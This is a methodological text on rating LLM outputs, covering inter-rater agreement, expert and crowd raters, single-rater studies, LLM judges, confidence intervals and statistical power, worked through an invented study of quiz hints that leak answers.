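A plausible explanation for low agreement still needs checking. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios, and Fleiss' kappa was −0.06. One of them, a specialist in digestive diseases, answered "comparable" in 22 scenarios, mostly outside that specialty. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers kept only the other 19, and they concluded that the physicians differed in confidence, not opinion. The specialty makes this believable, but dropping every case in which one rater chose the middle option would tend to raise agreement even if that rater sincerely found the two patients equally realistic.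 The researchers could have settled the question by asking the physician or by offering a separate "cannot judge" option.

### What adjudication hides

Researchers often get one final rating per item through adjudication, in which the raters discuss their disagreements or a third person decides. Adjudication can correct oversights, and a study that needs a single list of full leaks has to settle the doubtful cases somehow. But the final list doesn't show how much doubt there was.

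In the study of myeloma records, two experts agreed on 326 of the 500 items in the main set. Adjudication settled another 143, and the researchers excluded the remaining 31, nearly all because both experts had abstained. The final set of 469 doesn't show that adjudicators decided 30% of it or that some of the hardest items are probably missing, so readers need the counts the paper reports. The paper also gives kappas from before adjudication, since agreement calculated afterwards would be 100% by construction.

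Discussion can also produce agreement without improving the ratings, if the more senior or more stubborn rater usually wins. Recording whose rating prevailed, and why, makes this visible. Adjudication also misses mistakes that both raters made, because nobody rechecks the items they agreed on. In the invented study, an adjudicator would examine nine leakage ratings and skip 51, including any full leak that both raters had missed. Giving the adjudicator a random sample of the 51 as well, without revealing which hints were in dispute, would provide a partial check.

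Rater A and Rater B each found four full leaks, but they agreed on only three. Each marked one more that the other had called partial. The count is therefore between three and five, and an adjudicated total of four would not show that range.

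## Expert raters, and studies that rely on only one

If Rater A had been the only rater in the invented study, the study would have reported four full leaks, with no sign in the data that another careful reader might find three or five. Many real studies have only one rater because people qualified to judge the text are scarce or expensive. The value of a single rater's judgements depends on what that person knows, how the researcher collected the ratings and what the study concludes from them.

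### What makes a rater an expert

An expert on one criterion may be no better than anyone else on another. A rater who knows the subject will notice that a hint about Mercury is false. A teacher who knows the readers can predict which hints they will find too hard. A rater who knows the scale has learned the category definitions and practised applying them. In the invented study, raters need to know the scale for all three criteria. To judge relevance and leakage, they also need some knowledge of the subject or time to look things up, while for coherence they need only be fluent readers.

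*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) used different raters for different questions. LLMs wrote short descriptions of fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. Two doctors in general-practice training, who had learned to read case descriptions in terms of a particular psychological theory of the disorder, judged whether the texts contained the elements of that theory. A separate group of 100 licensed clinicians who had experience with such patients judged whether the texts seemed plausible.

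A rater's own claim to expertise is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Among native speakers recruited online, those who called themselves experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and the others 69.0%. Local students with a background in the subject reached 80.8%, although English was their second language. The paper suggests that the online workers had not understood "expertise in English language" to mean linguistics. A short test on items with known answers would have been a better measure of expertise than self-report.

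### Specialists and crowd workers

Much of the older evidence comes from machine translation, where researchers often hired crowd workers, people paid per task through a website. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a 2017 study of 11 languages. Crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did, and changed very little of the text when asked to correct it. The researchers thought that people untrained in translation missed subtle differences between a good version and a better one.

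Using expert raters instead of crowd workers can change which system ranks first. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked errors in the output of leading translation systems from a 2020 competition. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some automatic metrics also did better than the crowd workers. However, the professionals used a detailed error scheme and saw whole documents, so expertise may not account for all of the difference.

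*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reports a similar result for stories. English teachers rated human-written stories higher than generated ones, but crowd workers rating one story at a time did not, even after strict screening. The workers did better when they saw a human-written and a generated story together, but a study without human-written texts can't use that remedy.

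Later comparisons have had similar results. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers with trained experts on 21 aspects of empathy in written conversations. The median weighted kappa between the two groups was 0.33, and the crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 aspects. The paper attributes this partly to the crowd's lack of training in the theories behind the scales. Crowd workers are therefore a poor substitute for experts on those scales, but they aren't necessarily wrong about empathy. They might be better than experts at judging whether a message would comfort an ordinary reader.

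In the medical study by Yao and colleagues, specialists and non-specialists disagreed about which models benefited from an added package of research instructions. For Kimi K2.6, the package raised the non-specialists' average by 1.68 points on a seven-point scale and left the experts' average unchanged. For GPT-5.4, the experts' average rose by 1.25 points and the non-specialists' by 0.23. Each figure is based on three or four outputs, too few to tell us much about the models. But the Kimi K2.6 result illustrates how better organisation may impress people who can't check whether the method is sound.

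Experts also disagree with one another, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that their disagreement is worth studying and not just an error to remove. If experts disagree about what makes a good case description, using only one of them as a rater means adopting that expert's view.

### Running the session

A rating session should limit the influence of anything other than the text and the definitions. Raters first study the anchor examples, then rate practice items that are not in the main study. Oren and colleagues used six practice vignettes. Their two experts discussed disagreements with the researchers until they applied the same standard, then rated 330 vignettes without knowing which model or method had produced each one.

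Hiding the source of an output requires removing other clues besides the model's name. Yao and colleagues removed model names, labels for the two methods, platform details and other obvious clues. They gave every output a random code and kept the key hidden from the reviewers. These precautions were especially important because they all work for the company whose instructions they were testing. In the invented study, someone other than the raters should prepare the sheet and remove differences in formatting, such as the quotation marks one system puts around hints.

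Each rater then gets the hints in a different random order. Raters may become stricter or more careless as they go on, and if System 1's hints all came first, that change would look like a difference between the systems. Random order spreads it over both. It also helps to limit how much anyone rates in a day. Oren and colleagues' experts each gave 18 ratings to every vignette over about four days, or roughly 1,500 ratings a day. Raters A and B have only 180 ratings each, so they could do one criterion at a time and take a break after each set of 60.

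The raters shouldn't discuss the main items until both have finished, or their agreement would mean little. A few control items can reveal inattention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had people compare pairs of LLM responses, included some pairs of identical responses. A similar control here would be the hint "The answer is Mercury". A rater who doesn't mark it as a full leak probably isn't paying attention.

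Training doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Exposía*, instructors graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria. They discussed the criteria beforehand, graded the first few items together and met weekly to talk about difficult cases. Two instructors independently graded each of 55 drafts, but their scores correlated at only 0.27 on average. Training can also produce agreement that wouldn't extend to other raters. Oren and colleagues' experts agreed very closely on most items, but they had settled their practice disagreements with the researchers, so another doctor with only the written definitions might rate differently.

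### What one rater's data cannot separate

Suppose Rater A is the only rater and puts 80% of the hints in the top category for relevance. The ratings would look the same whether the hints are good, Rater A is lenient, or Rater A understood "relevant" in an unusual way.

The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, makes the first part of this problem precise. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries:

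log [P(rating is c + 1) ÷ P(rating is c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ.

- θ (theta) is the quality of the item.
- ρ (rho) is the severity of the rater.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of getting a high rating on the criterion.
- τ (tau) is the threshold between category c and the next one up.

Suppose δ and τ are both zero. A hint with quality 2 judged by a rater with severity 1 has log-odds of 2 − 1 = 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher category. A hint with quality 1 judged by a rater with severity 0 has the same odds. If Rater A is the only rater, adding the same amount to the rater's severity ρ and to every hint's quality θ changes none of the predictions, so the correct values can't be determined from the ratings.

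In this model, a severe rater gives fewer high ratings, whatever a high rating means. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to hate speech, where a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. Someone who marks many hints as full leaks would therefore count as lenient, though most people would call that rater strict. A study that reports severity should state whether severe raters give higher or lower ratings.

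With a second rater who judges some of the same hints, researchers can estimate how much stricter one rater is than the other, but not whether both are lenient compared with teachers in general. The overlap is necessary because if Rater A judged only System 1's hints and Rater B only System 2's, researchers could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the raters or the systems.

The equation does not account for a rater's own interpretation of a definition. If Rater A takes "relevant" to mean "on the subject", the ratings may be consistent, but θ will measure the wrong quality. Only the rater's reasons, or another person's ratings, would reveal the mistake.

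### Unequal strictness or real disagreement?

When two experts' ratings differ, the cause may be more than a difference in strictness, which is the most harmless explanation. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026) describes a program that drafts education plans for children with special needs. An LLM wrote 80 parent-teacher interviews to provide training data for the program, and two special-education experts rated the interviews' quality from 1 to 5. Expert A gave a 5 to 90% of them and Expert B to 65%. Weighted kappa was 0.07 and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04.

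Chen and Ou conclude that the experts' ratings differed because they used the scale differently, not because they disagreed about quality. Readers can test this conclusion with the published figures. If kappa was calculated with linear weights, only one confusion table fits both coefficients and the experts' totals.

| | B: 5 | B: 4 | B: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 | 48 | 21 | 3 | 72 |
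| A: 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 52 | 25 | 3 | 80 |

If Expert B were simply stricter than Expert A, B would have marked down all eight interviews that A marked down, along with some others, and kappa would have been 0.31. Unequal strictness therefore explains why kappa could not have been high, but not why it was close to zero.

B marked down four of the eight interviews that A had marked down and gave the other four a 5. B also marked down a third of the remaining interviews, and the difference between half and a third would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The correlation between the experts' ratings, which ignores any constant difference in strictness, is only 0.07. With the same totals it could have been as high as 0.59. Chen and Ou plan to put the two experts' ratings on a common scale before calculating agreement in future work, but that would hardly have helped here.

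They also point out that both experts gave a 5 to all 25 interviews chosen for the next stage. But 48 interviews got a 5 from both experts, and about 47 would be expected to if the experts' ratings were unrelated. These shared 5s are weak evidence that the experts judged alike, and there were too many of them to determine which 25 interviews to keep.

The ratings don't prove that the experts had different ideas of quality. Another LLM had already screened the interviews and passed all 80, so there may have been few real differences to find. Neither expert rated any interview below 3, which is some reassurance that none was terrible. But the ratings don't support any claim about which interviews were better than others, and a single expert's ratings would not have revealed this problem. A paper could have reported that 90% of the interviews were excellent if it had used only Expert A, or 65%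 if it had used only Expert B.

### When one rater is enough

Using a single rater is easiest to justify in a blind comparison between systems, because the rater's severity cancels out if it is constant. In the Rasch equation, the severity ρ is the same for every hint, so it doesn't affect the difference between two hints' values of θ.

Comparisons between systems can also be more reliable than grades for single texts because random errors partly average out. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), two LLM judges' scores correlated at 0.67 for individual outputs and 0.955 for system averages. The judges were programs, not people, and averages correlate easily when some systems are much better than others. Still, a rater who grades single hints unreliably may be good enough to show which of two very different systems is better.

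When one rater scores both systems, the rater's severity doesn't change which system scores higher, but it can change the size of the difference. Suppose System 2's hints are half a standard deviation better on the hidden quality scale. A strict rater whose threshold for the top category lies at System 1's average would put 50% of System 1's hints and 69% of System 2's in that category. A lenient rater whose threshold is two standard deviations lower would put 98% and 99% there. A study of 60 hints would have almost no chance of detecting the difference in the lenient rater's scores.

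*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) illustrates which comparisons can remain valid with only one rater. The paper tests ways of turning a written survey answer, such as "It was okay. Nothing terrible but nothing great", into a rating from 1 to 5. A single researcher assigned the correct ratings for all 69 test answers. Pichardo calls this the paper's most significant limitation and estimates that a reasonable second rater might disagree with about 14 of the ratings.

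Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the LLMs tested, matched the researcher on 60 answers, while GPT-4o matched on 57 and an embedding-based method on 45. The embedding method would overtake Claude only if at least eight of the researcher's ratings were wrong and each correction turned a match for Claude into a match for the embedding method, which is unlikely. Two such errors would be enough for GPT-4o to overtake Claude, so the single rater's judgements aren't enough to show which of the two is better.

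Having only one rater matters even more for conclusions about bias. In eight of its nine errors, Claude's rating was one point lower than the researcher's, and the paper interprets this as a slight negative bias in the model. But the same pattern would appear if the researcher had been slightly generous with borderline answers.

A single rater is also defensible when the criterion leaves little room for judgement, such as whether a hint contains the word "Mercury". Researchers can easily overestimate how many criteria are this clear, so they should test the assumption. A single rater is even easier to defend in exploratory work. A developer who reads 60 hints to find out what goes wrong can fix a contradiction without knowing whether someone else would have rated it low or medium, as long as nobody later presents the notes as a measurement.

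### Why severity may not cancel

A rater's severity may depend on the style of the text. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that standard models assume a rater's severity stays the same for everything rated and throughout the sequence, which may be unrealistic. In the invented study, only Rater B marked down the pun on the planet and the metal for coherence. If System 2 writes most of the puns, it would look less coherent in a study that used only Rater B, but not in one that used only Rater A. Hiding the systems' names doesn't help, because the rater is reacting to the writing.

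Raters may also recognise a system by its style. One program might begin every hint with "This" or always write two clauses. Researchers can check for this by asking the rater, after the last rating, to guess which system wrote each hint. With 60 guesses, chance alone would usually give between 22 and 38 correct. A score outside that range would mean that the rater could tell the systems apart, though a rater who scored below 22 would have their names the wrong way round. Recognition doesn't prove bias, but it means the study was no longer blind.

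Someone who built one of the systems has a stake in the result and has probably seen enough of its output to recognise it. They may also be the only person who understands the task. Authors who rate can at least finalise their ratings before seeing any results. Vera Pichardo did this, marked the doubtful cases beforehand and left the ratings unchanged when the models' answers differed. This prevents authors from adjusting their ratings to suit the results, but it can't remove expectations they already had.

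### Rating the same items again

Intra-rater agreement shows whether a rater applies the definitions the same way on two occasions. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, note that most work based on human labels assumes the labels are stable over time, although people's judgements rarely are. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed the field and found that few papers report intra-rater agreement.

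To measure it in the invented study, Rater A would rate 20 of the 60 hints again at least two weeks later, in a new order and without seeing the earlier ratings. The 20 should be both systems' hints for ten randomly chosen questions. If the delay is too short, Rater A may remember the first rating and repeat it.

Experts can be inconsistent with their own earlier labels, even on criteria that seem clear-cut. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts labelled errors in generated descriptions of video clips and later relabelled 90 of the descriptions. In Italian, they were fairly consistent about unnecessary English wording, repeating 80% of their first-pass labels (kappa 0.66). For "missing name", they repeated only a third (kappa 0.19). To label a name as missing, an expert has to judge whether the description needed one.

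A rater who is inconsistent in this way can't be a good standard for anyone else. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a rater can repeat the same misunderstanding every time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people were more consistent with themselves than with one another. When they saw the same pairs again after a delay, their ratings on a five-point scale moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points, while the correlations between different people's ratings ranged from 0.45 for similarity of meaning to 0.69 for similarity of form.

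In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the author was the only person to label the grammar of a collection of medieval Latin documents. Because the documents repeat many phrases, the author had labelled the same words again weeks or months later, without a record of the first decision. The two sets of labels agreed more than 99% of the time. The paper says this shows that the author's labelling was stable, not that a second person would have chosen the same labels.

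### Adding a second rater for some of the items

Having Rater B judge 20 of the 60 hints would test whether someone else understands the definitions in the same way, which re-rating can't do. As before, picking ten questions at random and using both hints for each would give each system equal weight. Picking the hints that Rater A found hardest would be better for finding faults in the definitions, but it would understate agreement across the whole set.

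Twenty hints give only a rough estimate of agreement. If the leakage ratings followed the same pattern on 20 hints instead of 60, the 95% interval for kappa would widen from 0.31–0.83 to about 0.12–1. A sample that small could also easily contain only one or two full leaks. A partial second rating can therefore reveal a serious misunderstanding, such as a rater using the leakage scale backwards, but it can't show that agreement is good.

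If the second rater judges every item, the researcher can average the two sets of ratings and get a more reliable score. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much more reliable:

reliability with k raters = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of one rater, usually an intraclass correlation. If r is 0.5, two raters give 2 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 and three give 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Each extra rater adds less than the one before, and reaching 0.9 would take nine.

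The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and make independent errors. Averaging won't remove a mistake that both raters make, such as believing that Mercury is the hottest planet. It also can't produce a reliable score from ratings that don't agree. Yao and colleagues' two experts had an intraclass correlation of −0.15 for a single rating and −0.36 for the average of both. Averaging also assumes equal steps between categories. A study with one rater can't use the formula until someone else has rated enough items to estimate r.

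### Publishing the ratings and reasons

A researcher who can't find a second rater can let readers act as one by publishing every hint with its question, answer, rating and a brief explanation of the rating. For example, if the answer is Marie Curie but the hint describes Lise Meitner, a reader who sees its relevance rated "high, because it is about a woman scientist" will know that the rater misunderstood relevance.

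Vera Pichardo published all 69 answers and their ratings, so anyone who doubts the ratings can rate the answers again and recalculate the results. Publishing the data takes almost no effort, and they remain useful even if better raters become available years later. But publication alone doesn't show that raters agree, and most readers won't check.

### An LLM judge as the second rater

An LLM judge is always available to stand in for a missing second rater, but in two studies LLMs agreed only partly with people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which used tasks from 14 published papers, LLMs agreed with human coders more than crowd workers did, with an average alpha of 0.33 compared with 0.20. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) compared an LLM's choices between two responses with those of three experts from each of several online communities. The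 LLM matched the experts' majority about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The study of clinical vignettes is a harder test because two experts and three LLM judges rated the same 330 texts. A third of the texts came from the simplest method, which gave the model only basic facts about the patient, such as age and type of trauma. The figures below are for that third and are all versions of Gwet's coefficient.

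| What they rated | The two experts | Pairs of LLM judges (average) | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Focus | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Triggers for memories | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Sense of threat | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Unhelpful coping strategies | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

On clarity, the experts agreed with each other and so did the judges, but agreement among all five was lower than within either group, so the experts and the judges must often have given different ratings. The judge that Oren and colleagues used for the full set of vignettes gave slightly higher clarity ratings to texts written without the psychological theory, while the experts clearly favoured those written with it.

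There was almost no agreement among all five on the sense of threat. Oren and colleagues write that the judges agreed almost perfectly on the theory's five elements in these texts, but their table gives values between 0.25 and 0.64 for four of those elements. The judges therefore disagreed with each other as well as with the experts.

A study with one expert and one LLM judge would have found the low agreement but couldn't have shown whether the expert was eccentric, the definition vague or the judge wrong. Oren and colleagues could locate the split only because they had a second expert. A second and third LLM would not have helped, because models can share the same errors. In Vera Pichardo's study, Claude and GPT-4o rated 345 texts that Claude had written to express a particular rating. They matched the intended rating 73% and 75% of the time, but matched each other 86% of the time. If their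 errors had been independent, they could have matched each other at most about 62% of the time. Some of the shared errors probably came from Claude's writing, since a text meant as a 4 may read like a 3, but that isn't a reason to count the two models as independent raters.

Oren and colleagues also report a result that favours LLM judges. Two clinical raters and two LLM judges marked whether each of 150 vignettes showed one element of the disorder influencing another, such as a trigger leading to a sense of threat. Agreement between a clinical rater and an LLM judge averaged 0.67, slightly above the 0.63 between the two clinical raters.

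Elangovan and colleagues found that such a match can hide a model's mistakes on clear cases. But the vignettes offer a further check, because the researchers specified in advance which influences each text should contain. The people and the judges recovered these about equally well, which is much better evidence for the judges than agreement alone. Studies of open-ended hints usually lack this kind of check.

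With a single human rater, an LLM judge is therefore most useful for choosing which hints Rater A should reread. The judge could rate all 60 using the same definitions, and Rater A could reread the hints they rated differently, mixed with a random sample of the others so that Rater A can't easily tell which are which. Rater A's original ratings should stay on record, because revising them towards the judge's would raise the agreement without making it more meaningful. The study can report the result as agreement between Rater A and the judge, but should not call it inter-rater agreement, because readers will assume that two people read the hints.

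## What a small sample can show

Rater A judged that 9 of System 1's 30 hints leak at least part of the answer (5 partial, 4 full), compared with 4 of System 2's 30 (all partial). A teacher choosing between the systems cares more about the hints they will write next term than about these 60, and the results could be different for those hints.

### Questions, raters and outputs

Three things could change the counts if someone repeated the study. A different set of 30 questions might be easier or harder to write hints for. Another rater might draw the line between "none" and "partial" differently. And because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, System 1 might write a different hint for the same question.

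A confidence interval calculated from 30 hints accounts for random variation in both the questions and the outputs, since each hint comes from one question and one run of the system. This works only if the 30 questions are a random sample of those the systems will receive. If the researcher picked them because they looked interesting, the researcher can't use a formula to generalize the results to other questions.

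The interval leaves out the raters altogether, because Rater A judged all 60 hints.

To separate the effect of the question from variation among a system's outputs, the researcher would need several hints from each system for the same question. If System 1 always leaks on the same nine questions, a developer can look for what those questions have in common. If it leaks in about three of every ten attempts at any question, the developer could generate a few hints each time and discard the leaks. The researcher can't distinguish these cases with one hint per question. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that nearly all AI evaluations measure only the variation among inputs, not how much the model's outputs and people's ratings vary for a single input.

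### Why hints to the same question are not independent

Two observations are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Hints to the same question usually aren't independent. Some answers, such as small numbers, are hard to hint at without giving them away, so if one hint to such a question reveals the answer, another probably will too.

The researcher might try to get more data cheaply by having each system write three hints to each of the 30 questions. That makes 90 hints per system, but they hold less information than hints to 90 different questions. A common approximation is

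effective number of hints = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of hints, m is the number per question and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two hints to the same question. If ρ is 0.5, the 90 hints are worth 90 ÷ 2 = 45 independent ones. If hints to the same question always leak together, they are worth only 30.

Two ratings of the same hint are even more closely related. If Rater B had given each of System 1's hints the same label as Rater A, the study would have 60 ratings for System 1 but still only 30 hints. Counting 18 leaks in 60 ratings would narrow the 95% interval from 17–48% to 20–43% without adding any information about new questions.

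### Intervals for a share of 30 hints

A method for calculating 95% confidence intervals should, over many repeated studies, produce intervals that contain the true rate 95% of the time. The usual textbook formula for a share p of n hints is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. Thirty observations may not be enough. The formula also fails for System 2's full leaks. There were none in the 30 hints, so p is 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that System 2 never gives an answer away.

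Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true success rates to measure how often several kinds of interval contain the true rate. Normal-approximation intervals contained it too rarely, and even with 100 questions the "95%" intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended level at every test size.

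The Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. It contains every true rate that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error comes from that rate and not from the observed share. For System 1, this gives (0.300 + 0.064 ± 0.176) ÷ 1.128, or about 17% to 48%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the study. Bowyer and colleagues treat all rates as equally plausible. After x leaks in n hints, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x, and the interval is its middle 95%. The prior has the same weight as two extra hints, one that leaks and one that doesn't.

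The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses the binomial distribution directly. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but is usually wider than necessary.

| Method | System 1, any leak (9 of 30) | System 2, any leak (4 of 30) | System 2, full leak (0 of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 14–46% | 1–25% | 0–0% |
| Bootstrap | 13–47% | 3–27% | 0–0% |
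| Wilson | 17–48% | 5–30% | 0–11% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 17–48% | 5–30% | 0–11% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 15–49% | 4–31% | 0–12% |

The bootstrap fails in the last column because it can only redraw hints already in the study, and none of them is a full leak. The Bayesian interval depends on the prior, and someone who had seen System 2 leak in earlier tests could reasonably choose a different prior. The simulations also favoured the Bayesian method, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that it assumes. In further runs with other distributions, it generally did no worse than the normal approximation. The Wilson interval has only approximately 95% coverage, and may fall short of that when a fault is very rare.

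These differences matter most near 0% and 100%. For System 1, changing the method moves the interval's limits by a few points, but the interval is more than 30 points wide with every method.

None of these five calculations accounts for several hints per question. When questions came in related groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that normal-approximation intervals were unreliable in small samples, even with a standard correction for grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

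### Comparing the two systems

The two Wilson intervals overlap between 17% and 30%, but that isn't enough to tell whether the systems differ. Both systems answered the same questions, so it is better to compare them question by question.

| | System 2 leaks | System 2 doesn't leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 leaks | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| System 1 doesn't leak | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| Total | 4 | 26 | 30 |

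On 21 questions, the systems had the same result, which gives no information about which one leaks more. The exact paired test, a version of McNemar's test, uses only the other nine. If the systems were equally likely to leak, each of these nine would be like a coin toss between them. The chance of at least seven heads in nine tosses is

(36 + 9 + 1) ÷ 512 = 9%.

A split this uneven in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the researcher doubles the figure and gets p = 0.18. If the systems were equally leaky and differed on nine questions, about one study in six would produce a split at least as uneven as 7–2. The difference isn't significant by the usual standard of p < 0.05, though an 8–1 split would have been (p = 0.04).

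An interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals by Robert Newcombe's 1998 method, runs from −4 to 36 percentage points, so System 1 could leak slightly less often than System 2 or much more often. The sample therefore doesn't show that the systems leak equally often.

A Bayesian comparison sounds more decisive. If all rates are considered equally plausible beforehand, the probability that System 1 has the higher leakage rate is about 94%. This is consistent with the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this uneven if the systems are equal. The Bayesian figure is the probability that System 1's rate is higher given the result, and its prior gives no probability to exactly equal rates. Someone who knew that the systems were nearly identical versions of one model should choose a different prior and would get a lower probability.

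A teacher who has to pick a system today, and has no other reason to prefer either, should still pick System 2, because the evidence favours it and the choice doesn't require proof. Researchers need stronger evidence to publish the claim that System 2 leaks less.

All four full leaks came from System 1. If a full leak were equally likely to come from either system, all four would still come from the same one an eighth of the time, so p is 0.125. Rater A's coherence ratings are even less informative. Only two hints were rated below the top category, so even if both came from the same system, p would be 0.5. When the systems differ on five questions or fewer, no result can reach p < 0.05.

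A study that tests coherence, relevance and leakage has three chances to find a difference that isn't there. If the systems are equally good and the tests are independent, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The researcher can reduce this problem by naming the most important criterion beforehand.

System 2's record of zero full leaks needs the same caution. If its true rate of full leaks is r, the chance of seeing none in 30 independent hints is (1 − r)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is 9.5%, so the data are compatible with any rate up to about 9.5% (a one-sided 95% limit). A system that fully leaked the answer in 5% of its hints would still show no full leaks in 30 hints more than one time in five. To lower the limit to 1%, the researcher would need 299 hints without a full leak.

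Rater A's counts support the conclusion that System 1 leaks often enough to be a problem, since even the lower end of the interval for its leak rate is about one hint in six. They also show that it sometimes gives away the whole answer. These conclusions apply to questions like the 30 in the study, and to leakage as Rater A judges it.

### Statistical power

Power, the chance of detecting a real difference, rises with the number of items and the size of the difference, and falls as ratings become noisier. Researchers often aim for 80% power.

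If 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another, a sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time (Card, Henderson and colleagues, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, 2020).

In the invented study, suppose that in the long run System 1 alone leaks on 7 of every 30 questions and System 2 alone leaks on 2 of every 30. The true difference is then 17 percentage points. With 30 questions, the exact paired test would detect that difference only about 26% of the time. The researcher would need about 90 questions to detect it 80% of the time. If the true difference were half as large and the systems still differed on 30% of questions, the researcher would need about 350.

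A power calculation is useful for planning a study, but not for interpreting one already done. Card and colleagues warn against using a study's own result to calculate its power, because the observed difference may be far from the true one. Researchers should instead calculate power for several plausible differences when planning a study.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. The smallest significant difference in the paired test is six questions to none, which is 20 percentage points in a study of 30 questions. If the true difference is 17 points, every significant result in favour of System 2 will exaggerate it. Results from small studies can also favour the worse system, and if only significant ones are published, readers will get a distorted view of the evidence.

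To find out how common the problem was, Card and colleagues looked at papers from a major conference in 2019 and found 117 comparisons on Likert scales in 41 papers. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. Few papers reported how much raters varied, so the researchers estimated this from several large datasets and simulated experiments with realistic differences between items and between raters.

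"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" (Card et al., 2020) concluded that the most common design, with 3 raters and 100 items, had too little power to detect anything but large differences. With the variation typical of most of the paper's datasets, one system had to be better than another by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale, for the difference to be reliably detected. Even in the most favourable setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

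These figures come from a few convenient datasets and from ratings treated as interval data, so they aren't a rule for hints. The survey is also seven years old. But the lack of power analyses in the recent papers that Mei and colleagues read suggests that researchers haven't adopted the remedy.

### More items or more raters?

A researcher limited to 120 ratings per system could have 120 hints rated once each or 60 hints rated twice each. Published advice on this choice seems contradictory.

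*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) examines how often repeated studies rank machine translation systems in the same order. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems on 181 documents, and the same three translators judged every system's version of a document. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They measured how often a second study kept the order of every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different.

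For the same total number of ratings, single ratings of n documents consistently gave more stable rankings than double ratings of n ÷ 2. The reason is easiest to see from a simplified formula for the uncertainty in the average difference between two systems:

variance = (variation between questions ÷ N) + (rating noise ÷ (N × K)),

where N is the number of questions and K the number of ratings per hint. With a fixed budget, N × K stays the same, so the second part doesn't change. The first part shrinks as N grows. If both kinds of variation equal 1, then 120 questions with one rating each give a variance of 0.017, and 60 questions with two ratings each give 0.025.

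The formula leaves out a rater's consistent preference for one system's style. More questions won't remove that preference, but more raters will help, so a study that collects one rating per item should still use several raters. Riley and colleagues had pools of six or seven translators and recommend dividing the work equally among them. They also recommend that the same rater judge all systems' outputs for an input, which roughly doubled stability in the English–German data compared with assigning outputs freely.

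Homan and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in a December 2024 preprint. They simulated ratings of toxic comments and offensive tweets and compared a nearly perfect model with a slightly distorted one. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to distinguish the models by mean absolute error. Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's score for an item and the average human score for that item.

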